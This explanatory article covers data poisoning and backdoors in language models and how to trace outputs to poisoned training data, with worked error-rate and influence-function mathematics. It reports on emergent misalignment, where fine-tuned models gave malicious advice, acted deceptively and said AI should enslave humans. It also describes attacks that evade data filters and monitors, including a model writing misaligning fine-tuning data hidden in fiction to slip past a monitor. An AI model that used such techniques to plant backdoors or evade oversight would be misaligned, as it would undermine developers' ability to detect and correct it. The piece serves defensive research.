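# Tracing language-model outputs back to poisoned training data

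## What poisoning is, and what it means to trace an output

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the finished machine-learning model behaves in a way its developer did not intend. Provenance tracking means tracing a model's output back to the training sources that shaped it. If this can be done reliably, it might expose a poisoning attack, either when the suspect output appears or after someone reports it.

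Large language models learn in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller collection chosen for some purpose, such as sample answers for a chatbot or program files for a coding tool. Outsiders can tamper with the training data at both stages. Publishers sometimes release a web dataset as a list of addresses, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and put new pages there. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less.

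### From a planted file to an unsafe call

Suppose a company fine-tunes a code assistant on public repositories, and an attacker has planted twenty files in them. Each file downloads something from a web server and, in the same line, turns off the check on the server's security certificate. The code works. Months later, a programmer starts writing a download function, the assistant completes it with the same unsafe call, and anyone who can intercept the connection can tamper with the download.

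The twenty files are the poisoned data, and the unsafe call is the payload, the output the attacker wants. A cautious attacker would not want the assistant to write the unsafe call every time, so the files might all carry a particular comment above the function, while the rest of the corpus shows the safe version without the comment. The comment is then a trigger, and the behaviour it switches on is a backdoor. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) assume a similar attacker, who also inflates the popularity of the compromised repositories so that model developers will select them.

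Payloads need not be code. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trains small models to answer questions about capital cities and to ignore wrong suggestions from the user. With poisoned examples added, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" at the start of a question makes the model agree with whatever the user suggested. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the payload, and it is close to 1.00 for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that the model gets right. In these models it stays at about 0.88 after poisoning, so a developer who tests only on ordinary prompts sees nothing wrong.

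Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, sort attacks by goal into untargeted ones, which degrade a model across the board, targeted ones, which change its behaviour on chosen inputs, and backdoors, which rely on a trigger. Untargeted attacks usually show up in routine performance figures, so tracing is most useful against the other two. In the documented real-world attacks, the attackers fed bad examples to systems that kept learning after release. NIST lists Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, campaigns against Gmail's spam filter, and doctored malware samples sent to the VirusTotal scanning service. None of these involved documents planted in a language model's pretraining text, and what researchers know about tracing that kind of poisoning comes from attacks they staged themselves.

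### Flagging and tracing

Flagging a suspicious output means determining whether poison shaped it at all, which is easy to confuse with tracing, or determining which documents did. Flagging the download function would warn the programmer, but the company still wouldn't know which files to delete. Tracing it would give the company a list of files, but tracing a safe completion would also produce a list.

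*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) defines training data attribution as a function that takes an output, a training set of $n$ examples and a trained model, and returns $n$ scores, one for each example's contribution. Some example always ranks first, whether or not the output was malicious, so someone has to judge that separately. Flagging methods instead return a single score for the output itself. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) computes this score by measuring how closely the model's behaviour on a new input is tied to its behaviour on a small set of trusted examples. The method flags the output if the tie is weak, but because the calculation uses no training documents, even a correct flag doesn't identify the source.

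Most work on tracing starts after someone has decided that an output is bad. NIST describes "poison forensics" as root-cause analysis done after an attack is detected, and Gao and colleagues assume that users report bad completions and do so honestly. That is a large assumption for the download function, because the unsafe version works and the programmer may never re-examine it.

The word "attribution" is also ambiguous. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates sources that support an output from training sources that helped to produce it. If a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres, an astronomy page can corroborate the figure without ever having been in the training data. Only the second sense bears on poisoning, and it is counterfactual, meaning that it depends on whether the model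 would have written the output without those documents. Many innocent tutorials also switch off certificate checks, so a file can contain the exact unsafe call and still have contributed little to the backdoor. The most direct test is to remove the suspected examples and train again. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) includes a test of this kind, in which the output should be less probable under the retrained model if the attribution picked the right examples.

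### Training data or prompt

Worledge and colleagues reduce any attribution to a domain $D$ of possible sources, an evaluator $v$ that scores each source $s$ against a piece of output $z$, and a cutoff $\alpha$. The attributions are then the pairs

$$\{(z,s) : s \in D,\; v(z,s) \ge \alpha\}.$$

The choice of $D$ makes a large practical difference. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds relevant passages at run time and places them in the prompt. An attacker can plant text there too, and several papers also call this poisoning. But in this case there are few candidates, and the defender can see all of them. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes hiding each retrieved block in turn and rerunning the model to see when the bad answer goes away. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the model's attention weights, the internal numbers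 that govern how much each token draws on the others. It reaches a precision and recall of 0.95 on one question-answering dataset, taking about ten seconds per case.

Hiding a training document, unlike hiding part of a prompt, requires a new training run, because the model has already learned from the document. There are also far more candidates to check. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tracing tool for the open model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, which was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. High scores on prompt tracing are therefore weak evidence of how well anyone can trace an output to training data.

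There are three main families of methods for tracing an output to training data. Influence methods estimate how the model's behaviour would change if a given example had counted slightly more or less in training, usually by using gradients. A gradient is the direction and size of the parameter change that most increases a quantity, such as the model's error on an example. Text search looks for passages in the training data that match the output. OLMoTrace finds exact matches in about 4.5 seconds per response, but its developers caution against treating a match as a cause. The third family adds source labels during training so that the model can name a source when it answers. The developer has to choose this method before training, so it cannot help with a model trained without labels.

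### What a defender may hold

Which of these a defender can use depends on what they have access to. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the developer, who has full access, from outside parties, who may know the model's architecture, may be able to query the model, or may be able to do neither. They found that an outsider who knows the architecture family can train a stand-in model on the same data and approximate the real scores fairly well. A stand-in from a different architecture family failed even when it was trained on the target model's answers.

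All of that work assumes that the outsider has the training set. Without it, there are no candidates to score, and the task as defined in that work becomes largely impossible. Commercial developers rarely publish their training data. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a detailed summary of it, but a summary does not let anyone search for twenty files. In most real cases, then, only the developer could do a full trace.

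Even the developer may lack the gradients computed during training. Gao and colleagues treat them as unavailable, reasoning that large pipelines do not save them. A full gradient contains one number per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters would require storing 13 billion numbers for each saved example. A developer who still has the weights and the data can compute gradients for the finished model, though this takes considerable computation. Recovering gradients from earlier in training also requires saved copies of the model from that time.

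| Study | What the defender has | What the defender lacks or does without | What the defender can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Fine-tuning corpus; a reported bad completion | Saved gradients; knowledge of the attack | Which files contain the same unsafe logic |
| Liu and colleagues | Full training corpus; any output | Gradients | Which documents share its exact wording |
| Keenan and colleagues | Weights; a small trusted set | Training data | Whether an output looks anomalous |
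| Khilar | Weights; the original base model; a few clean fine-tuned versions | Training data; any output from the suspect model | One token of the trigger |

Khilar's method, in the last row of the table, looks for tokens to which fine-tuning has made a model unusually sensitive, which is neither flagging nor tracing. The auditor compares the suspect model's weights with those of the base model and never runs the suspect model. In the "Quartz ledger:" model, the top candidate out of 49,152 was "ledger". The method found a real trigger token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, but an attacker who trained against the statistic defeated it without weakening the backdoor. An auditor who also had the corpus could search it for the recovered word to find documents that may be poisoned.

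Someone has to confirm that a trusted clean set is clean. If it contains poisoned examples, a method that treats closeness to the set as a sign of safety may miss the backdoor.

### Error rates when poison is rare

Detectors make two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that a detector flags, and the false negative rate is the share of poisoned items that it misses. Recall is the share of poisoned items that it finds, or one minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of flagged items that are poisoned. Investigators usually care most about precision, since somebody has to examine the flagged items.

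Precision depends heavily on how rare the poison is. Take a corpus of ten million documents in which one in 100,000 is poisoned, and a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate. There are 100 poisoned documents, and the detector finds 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 9,999,900 clean documents, which comes to 99,999. Of roughly 100,000 flags, 99 are right, or about one in a thousand. With $\pi$ for the poisoned share, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false positive rate, the general formula is

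$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

For half the flags to be right in this example, $f$ would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%.

Poisoned data may be even rarer than assumed above. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor, and they made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, or one in 625,000. If a detector with the same error rates checked that text in equal-sized pieces, about one flag in 6,300 would be correct. Poisoned data tends to be more common in fine-tuning experiments. Gao and colleagues place 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones for most of their attacks (140 for one of them), and with 20 files about one of the detector's flags in 41 would be correct. Overall accuracy is misleading at such proportions, because a method that flagged nothing would be 99.975% accurate on the data with 20 poisoned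 files.

Prompt tracing avoids most of this. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reports a detector for retrieval systems that, on the small model Phi-4-mini, finds over 90% of poisoned cases with a false positive rate just above 10%. That rate is only a nuisance when there are a dozen passages to check, but across OLMo's 3.2 billion training documents it would produce about 320 million false positives.

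Many papers summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't account for how rare poisoned items are. The detector in the worked example has an AUROC of at least 0.98, yet 999 of every thousand items it flags are clean. Keenan and colleagues report impressive AUROCs above 0.98 for backdoors in language models, but how useful such a detector is in practice depends on how often triggered prompts arrive among ordinary ones. That rate may differ greatly from the rate of poisoned documents in the corpus. AUPRC, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, does reflect rarity. In the worked example, a random ranking has an AUPRC of about 0.00001, against an AUROC of 0.5. AUPRC also better suits an investigator with a reported output, who may read only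 the twenty highest-ranked documents and so needs the poison to be near the top.

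## How little poisoned data is needed, and how little it shows

Papers on poisoning used to assume that an attacker could get bad examples into the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that this was realistic and cheap for datasets gathered from the web. In the attack that NIST warns of, someone buys expired domains on a dataset's list of addresses and so controls what later users download from them. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. For $1,000, they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets they examined. Wikipedia is vulnerable because articles are copied into its official snapshots in a predictable order. Editors revert vandalism within minutes on average, but an attacker can time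 an edit so that it is copied before they do. Six of the ten datasets have since adopted integrity checks that reveal whether a file has changed.

The poison may exist only in the copy of the data used for training. A text search of the live web, or of a fresh download from the same list of addresses, could find a harmless page where the model was trained on a malicious one. To trace the poison, the developer therefore has to keep the exact training data.

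The real attacks that NIST lists, such as the one on Tay, worked through training, but none used planted web pages. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, and their check found nobody exploiting the expired domains. Such an attack would also be hard to recognise from outside. Many chatbots now search the web while answering, so a chatbot that repeats a planted page may have just fetched it. To show that training was responsible, someone would have to get the same answer with search turned off and then find the page in the training data.

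### A near-constant number of documents

Early experiments on pretraining gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the data. In 2024 a team led by Yiming Zhang showed that an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the data could plant several kinds of backdoor. If attacks required a fixed percentage, they would become less practical as models grew, because developers train larger models on more text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens.

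Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this by holding the number of poisoned documents constant instead. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The standard training sets therefore ranged from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount. Each model saw 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in training. The team trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

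The poisoned documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured success by perplexity, which is high when the tokens in a text are improbable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as clear damage. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, less than 0.0002% of the largest training set. The backdoor also tended to appear after a model had seen a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text lay between them.

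The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage of the data in two other settings. In one, a backdoor made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. In the other, a trigger planted during fine-tuning made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests, and raising the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. These are narrow behaviours in fairly small models. In its account of the work, Anthropic leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant insecure code or bypass safety guardrails than to produce gibberish.

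If the pattern holds, the poison becomes a smaller share of the training data as scale increases. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens, about 22 times their share of the largest model's. With the detector from the earlier example, about one flag in 290 would be correct for the smallest model and one in 6,300 for the largest. Nobody has tested the same attack on a corpus the size of OLMo's, but 250 documents of this length would make up about one token in 11 million, and the detector would raise about 32 million false alarms.

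Corpus size affects influence methods most, because they score every candidate document. The computation grows with the corpus, and so does the number of clean documents that outscore the poison by chance. A method that ranked the poison above 99.99% of OLMo's clean documents would still rank 320,000 of them above it. Corpus size affects text search less, because a rare phrase returns few documents however large the corpus is. But the investigator has to search for the trigger phrase in the user's prompt, which would lead straight to the planted files. Searching for the output wouldn't help, because the gibberish is random and matches no particular document. A model trained to name its sources would probably have difficulty with the small sample, since 250 poisoned documents spread over 250 websites give it very little from which to learn each label.

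Deleting only some of the poisoned documents may also fail to remove the backdoor. Models trained with 250 and 500 poisoned documents both have it, so an investigator who found and deleted half of the 500 would expect the retrained model to have it too. Reducing 250 to 100, which was too few to create the backdoor, would require finding 60% of them. Deleting any single document would change almost nothing, which is a problem for methods that score documents one at a time.

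Training after pretraining might remove a backdoor before anyone encounters it. When Souly and colleagues continued training the language-switching models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether a backdoor survives the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. In 2024, Zhang's team had found that gibberish backdoors survived both training on sample answers and training on human preferences, though in models of at most 7 billion parameters. A poison that survives later training complicates influence methods in particular, because investigators usually compute gradients on the finished model, whose parameters have changed since the poison acted on them.

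Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. That seems right for attacks that make a model produce gibberish after an odd phrase. The argument is weaker if the poisoned documents look harmless even when a defender inspects them directly.

### Poison about something else

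Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that a model acquires from narrow training. Betley, Tan and colleagues described it in early 2025, and a version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code. On prompts unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that AI should enslave humans, according to the abstract (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

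Owain Evans, one of the researchers, describes the controls in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*. The misalignment disappeared when the team replaced the insecure code with secure code, and almost disappeared when they kept insecure code but changed the prompts to ask for it and give a reason. The model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests, so the training had not simply removed its safeguards.

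Text search fails here because a remark about enslaving humans shares no wording with a file of code. A scanner that finds all the insecure code in a corpus still cannot separate the harmful examples from the harmless ones, because the control with the changed prompts showed that the harm depends on the request that came with the code. Influence methods might work, since they can score the request and the answer together by their effect on the model's parameters. Experiments with planted poison have begun to test whether they do.

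Even the topic of an output can mislead an investigator. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports on models fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. In the sports model, 90% of the misaligned responses had nothing to do with sport. The model trained on financial advice mentioned finance less often than the one trained on insecure code. An investigator who searched for training data on the same subject as the bad answer would often search the wrong dataset.

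One explanation for the spread is that fine-tuning strengthens something general inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found features that correspond to misaligned characters. A "toxic persona" feature had the most control over the behaviour. If a file of insecure code and an answer about enslaving humans both depend on that feature, they may have related gradients despite their unrelated wording. In the paper's tests, a few hundred benign examples restored alignment.

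That repair may be less complete than it looks. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied three proposed remedies, including mixing in harmless data and further training on helpful answers. They reduced or removed misalignment on the usual evaluations, but it came back when a prompt resembled the original training data. The model would pass an ordinary test suite, and nobody would have a bad output to trace until a user happened to write such a prompt.

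### Poison with no visible content

In subliminal learning, unlike in emergent misalignment, the training data need not contain anything objectionable. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect in 2025, tell one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the student sometimes takes on the obsession and may answer a question with "Purrfect!"

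The effect generally requires teacher and student to start from the same base model. When researchers trained a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4o, almost nothing carried over. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. However, in a related experiment in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that the student also learned the trait when they trained all its weights. In most of those runs, it lost the trait later in training. So far there is little reason to expect subliminal poison to work in pretraining.

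*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) shows that a teacher model can pass a preference to a student model without sharing its base model. The teacher is prompted to be brief and to feel warmly towards a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while it answers ordinary requests from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions. The researchers then delete every answer that mentions or hints at the target, using about 100 word patterns and a second model as judge. The remaining data looks like a dataset for teaching concise answers. For instance, the teacher replies "A software intermediary" when asked what an API is. Models from other families, including GPT-4.1, still pick up the preference when trained on this data.

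None of the eleven data-cleaning methods the researchers tried reliably stopped the attack. Even a judge model given a full description of the attack and its target removed at most 5.8% of the poisoned samples, and the simpler defences flagged clean samples about as often as poisoned ones. The same kinds of filter had caught every example of a standard backdoor with an odd trigger word. Another defence used a different model to paraphrase every answer. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on GPT-4.1, meaning that the model named the target when asked for a favourite of some kind. The baseline is the success rate after removing a random tenth of the samples.

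| Target | Poisoned samples the informed judge removed | Success, baseline | Success after the informed judge | Success after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 1.4% | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 2.3% | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 2.8% | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from the two strongest defences as marginal, which is more accurate for the United Kingdom than for Stalin, where paraphrasing removed most of the effect. But because some of the effect survived paraphrasing, the signal cannot lie wholly in the exact words. The researchers tentatively suggest that models learn similar associations in pretraining, so faint habits of phrasing point to the same target in different models. Open-ended requests transmitted the preference much better than narrow ones, which is consistent with this explanation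 because a teacher model has more room for such habits in a story than in a temperature conversion.

Text search doesn't help in this case. If a model names the United Kingdom as its favourite country, a search returns documents about the United Kingdom, which the attacker has removed from the poisoned data. Influence methods can rank individual answers, but in the main experiments every sample was poisoned and each presumably contributed a little, so a ranking is less useful to the developer than knowing which supplier's dataset to throw out. Source labels are better for identifying the supplier, because they record where an answer came from regardless of its content. Draganov and colleagues recommend tracking provenance, as well as auditing the data as a whole and the finished model. It is less clear that a model trained to name its sources would connect a fondness for Britain with a file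 of terse answers about software.

Flagging methods that compare an output with a small trusted set also become harder to set up, because nobody can confirm by reading that the trusted set is clean. Testing the finished model did not help much once the attack had a trigger, as in one version where mentions of Reagan made the model favour Catholicism. Direct questioning exposed the attack every time when there was no trigger, but did much worse when there was one. It also raised suspicion about a clean model in 30% of cases. The researchers did not test whether careful human readers would notice what the filters missed.

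An attacker can also search for data that passes a particular screen. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write fine-tuning examples meant to misalign a small research model without alerting a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured Claude, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. Even so, the result matters for every family of tracing method, because the last step is for someone to read the top-ranked documents and decide which to delete, and that person could dismiss a poisoned short story as harmless even if the method had correctly identified it.

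### Clean data that strengthens a poison

Clean data did little to dilute the poison in the 250-document experiments, but it did weaken the attack in *Phantom Transfer*. There, 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the attack's strength depended on the percentage of poisoned samples rather than their number. The results may differ because the first attack depends on a rare phrase that clean text never contains, while the second shifts the model's general preferences, which clean answers to similar questions can shift back. Clarke and colleagues found a third pattern, in which the poison has no effect until someone adds clean data.

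Their main experiment starts from subliminal learning. A teacher model instructed to answer only in German writes 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. The lists contain no German. The teacher and student are both copies of Qwen3-8B. A student trained only on these lists never answers in German, even when a prompt mentions Michael. The researchers then add 100,000 number lists that the same model wrote for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the combined data answers in German to 72.0% of prompts that mention Michael and to none of the others.

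The extra training time does not account for this. A student trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for just as many steps still gave no German answers, and one trained on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, gave German answers at most 4.0% of the time. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions brought the rate back to 0%, and so did removing the names from all the prompts. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the student never answered in German when all of them were clean or all were poisoned, and the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned.

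The effect also does not depend on hidden signals from a teacher. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, which can lead a model to write as if it lived in the nineteenth century. With 600 such examples, at most 10.0% of answers to Michael read this way. Adding 20,000 examples with modern bird names for other users raised the figure to 71.9% in one model and 77.3% in another. The effect was smaller in a test with a harmful trait, where examples of gaming a grading script, mixed with honest answers, raised the rate of misaligned responses under the matching prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%.

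Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression, a form of line-fitting that penalises large coefficients. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the data cannot show which of them goes with German. The penalty favours the task, which is a large feature because it covers the whole form of the request and the answer, so a small coefficient on it is enough to fit the data. The name is a small feature and would need a large coefficient. The student therefore ties German to the number task, and the German never appears in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for number lists. Clean lists contain the task without the German, so a student trained on them as well ties German to the name instead.

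In symbols, let $u$ be the part of the trait that the student ties to the task and $v$ the part that it ties to the trigger. There are $n_p$ poisoned examples and $n_c$ clean ones, and $q$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The penalty acts like $a$ extra examples that contain only the task and $c$ extra examples that contain only the trigger, all without the trait, where $a$ is much smaller than $c$. Fitting the model then amounts to minimising

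$$n_p(1-u-v)^2 + (a+q\,n_c)\,u^2 + c\,v^2.$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives $(a+q\,n_c)\,u = c\,v = n_p(1-u-v)$. A chat prompt that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the share of the trait that it brings out, which the researchers call $L$, is simply $v$:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a+q\,n_c)}.$$

With the researchers' illustrative constants, $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, the formula gives $L \approx 0.03$ for the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, 0.76 with 100,000 perfectly matched clean lists added, and 0.03 with unrelated clean data ($q=0$) added instead. The experiment gave 0%, 72.0% and 0%, but the constants are not measurements, so the close match is weak evidence by itself. The general shape of the predictions is a better test, and it is only partly right. For a training set of fixed size and perfectly matched clean data, the formula puts the peak where half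 the examples are poisoned, whereas the German experiment peaked at 30%. A lower $q$ would move the peak in that direction, and its position also varied between repeats. The formula fails outright for another model, Gemma-3-4b-it. It predicts that poison alone can never bring out more than about 3% of the trait, yet this model learned German answers from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data. The researchers present the regression as a simplified hypothesis. Their language-model experiments cover fine-tuning of two small models and no pretraining.

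The dilution result is mainly a problem for influence methods and for anyone who tests data in batches, since text search was already useless against number lists. Suppose a developer suspects the 5,000 poisoned lists, trains a model on them alone and sees no German. The developer would wrongly conclude that the lists are clean. Removing them from the full mixture and retraining would correctly implicate them, because the German would disappear. But removing the 100,000 clean lists would also make it disappear, so they too count as causes under the counterfactual definition.

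The formula also shows how an influence ranking could go wrong. The derivative of $L$ with respect to each count gives the effect of adding one example of that kind. In the full mixture, with perfectly matched clean data, one more poisoned list has about 400 times the effect of one more clean list, so a good ranking would put the poison first. With only 1,000 clean lists in the mixture, one more clean list has about 23 times the effect of one more poisoned list. Even an influence method that estimated these effects perfectly would then rank clean files at the top.

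Source labels have a different weakness, because a label can act as a trigger. If every file from one supplier carries a mark that the other files lack, a model could tie a hidden trait to that mark, as the student tied German to Michael. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such marks before mixing data from several sources, but they have not tested this. Doing so would also remove the labels that a model needs to name its sources.

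## What influence scores measure, and when theory says they miss a poison

Influence methods take their name from the influence function, a formula that statisticians developed in the 1970s to study how much a fitted model depends on individual data points. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into modern machine learning, and most gradient-based tracing methods compute either the paper's formula or a simplification of it. The derivation relies on several assumptions, some of which fail in ways that matter for poisoned data.

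### From one example to a score

Suppose a model has a single parameter, and training picks the value that minimizes the average loss, a measure of the model's error on its training examples. A plot of the average loss against the parameter looks like a bowl, with a slope of zero at the bottom. If one example gets a little extra weight, $\epsilon$, and the slope of that example's own loss is $g$, the extra weight adds a slope of $\epsilon g$ at the old bottom, so the bottom moves. The bowl's curvature, $h$, is the rate at which its slope changes, so moving the parameter by $\Delta$ produces a slope of $h\Delta$. At the new bottom the two slopes cancel, $h\Delta + \epsilon g = 0$, which gives $\Delta = -\epsilon g/h$.

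The same argument works for a model with many parameters $\theta$. Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on example $z$ and $R(\theta)$ for the average loss over all $n$ examples. With extra weight $\epsilon$ on $z$, the best parameters $\hat\theta(\epsilon)$ satisfy

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$, and then setting $\epsilon$ to zero, gives

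$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which takes the place of the curvature $h$. The last step is to choose a query behaviour $f(\theta)$, such as the log-probability that the code assistant turns off the certificate check in a particular prompt. By the chain rule, the influence of $z$ on that behaviour is

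$$I(z) = \frac{df}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Removing the example altogether corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the formula predicts that removal changes the behaviour by $-I(z)/n$.

The query gradient $\nabla f$ shows which parameter changes would alter the behaviour, and the training gradient $\nabla L$ shows which changes training on the example would make. The inverse Hessian gives less weight to directions in which moving the parameters would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data. Koh and Liang show why this matters with a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appears to help the model recognise a given 7, because pixel values are never negative. Including the Hessian shows that some of those images make the model worse at recognising it.

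An example's training gradient shrinks as the model learns it, so examples that the model still gets wrong tend to have higher influence scores than those it has learned well. This makes a successful backdoor harder to trace, because the model has learned its poisoned examples well.

### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, which guarantees a single lowest point and an invertible Hessian. It also assumes that training reached that point and that the change in an example's weight is tiny. Simple models such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meet the first three conditions. A neural network has many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. At the stopping point, the loss is flat or curves downwards in some directions, so the Hessian's inverse may not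 exist or may be very unstable.

Koh and Liang deal with this by damping, or adding a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. Later methods often also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative curvature. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) examines how these changes affect what the score measures. It compares the score with the result of retraining without an example and divides the discrepancy into five parts.

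Three of the five parts accounted for most of the discrepancy between the formula and real retraining. First, real retraining starts from scratch and may end in a different minimum, whereas the formula describes an adjustment to the finished model. Second, damping keeps the parameters close to their old values. Third, the original training stopped early, so retraining to the optimum changes the model in ways unrelated to the missing example. The other two parts, the straight-line approximation and the inexact matrix inversion, are ordinary approximation errors, and in most of the networks they were at least ten times smaller.

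Bae and colleagues conclude that the repaired formula gives a fairly accurate estimate of a different quantity, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. If $\theta^s$ is the finished model and $f_\theta(x_i)$ is a model's output on training input $x_i$, this function gives the parameters that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, f_{\theta^s}(x_i)\big) + \epsilon L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

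The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far the new output on example $i$ has moved from the old one. With a negative $\epsilon$, the model gets worse at $z$ while staying close to its old outputs and parameters. *Steering by Influence* (2026) makes the same point about damping, which began as a numerical fix but gives the exact influence on this other object.

This difference matters for poisoning because a developer wants to know whether the model would have acquired the backdoor without the planted files. The Bregman response starts from a model that already has the backdoor and holds its outputs on all training examples in place, including the other planted files. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, expect such scores to miss events in which a network forms a complex new circuit or reorganises its internal representations.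 It is unclear whether backdoors form this way. In pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents failed and 250 worked at every model size, which is at least consistent with a fairly abrupt change.

### Cheaper versions of the formula

The Hessian of a model with 13 billion parameters has about $1.7\times10^{20}$ entries, far too many to store. Koh and Liang avoid building it by computing $H^{-1}\nabla f$ through repeated multiplication of vectors by the Hessian. Each multiplication takes about as much compute as a gradient. They do this once per query, and then each training example requires one gradient and one dot product. But the calculation can take thousands of steps, and computing gradients for billions of documents also takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for shortcuts.

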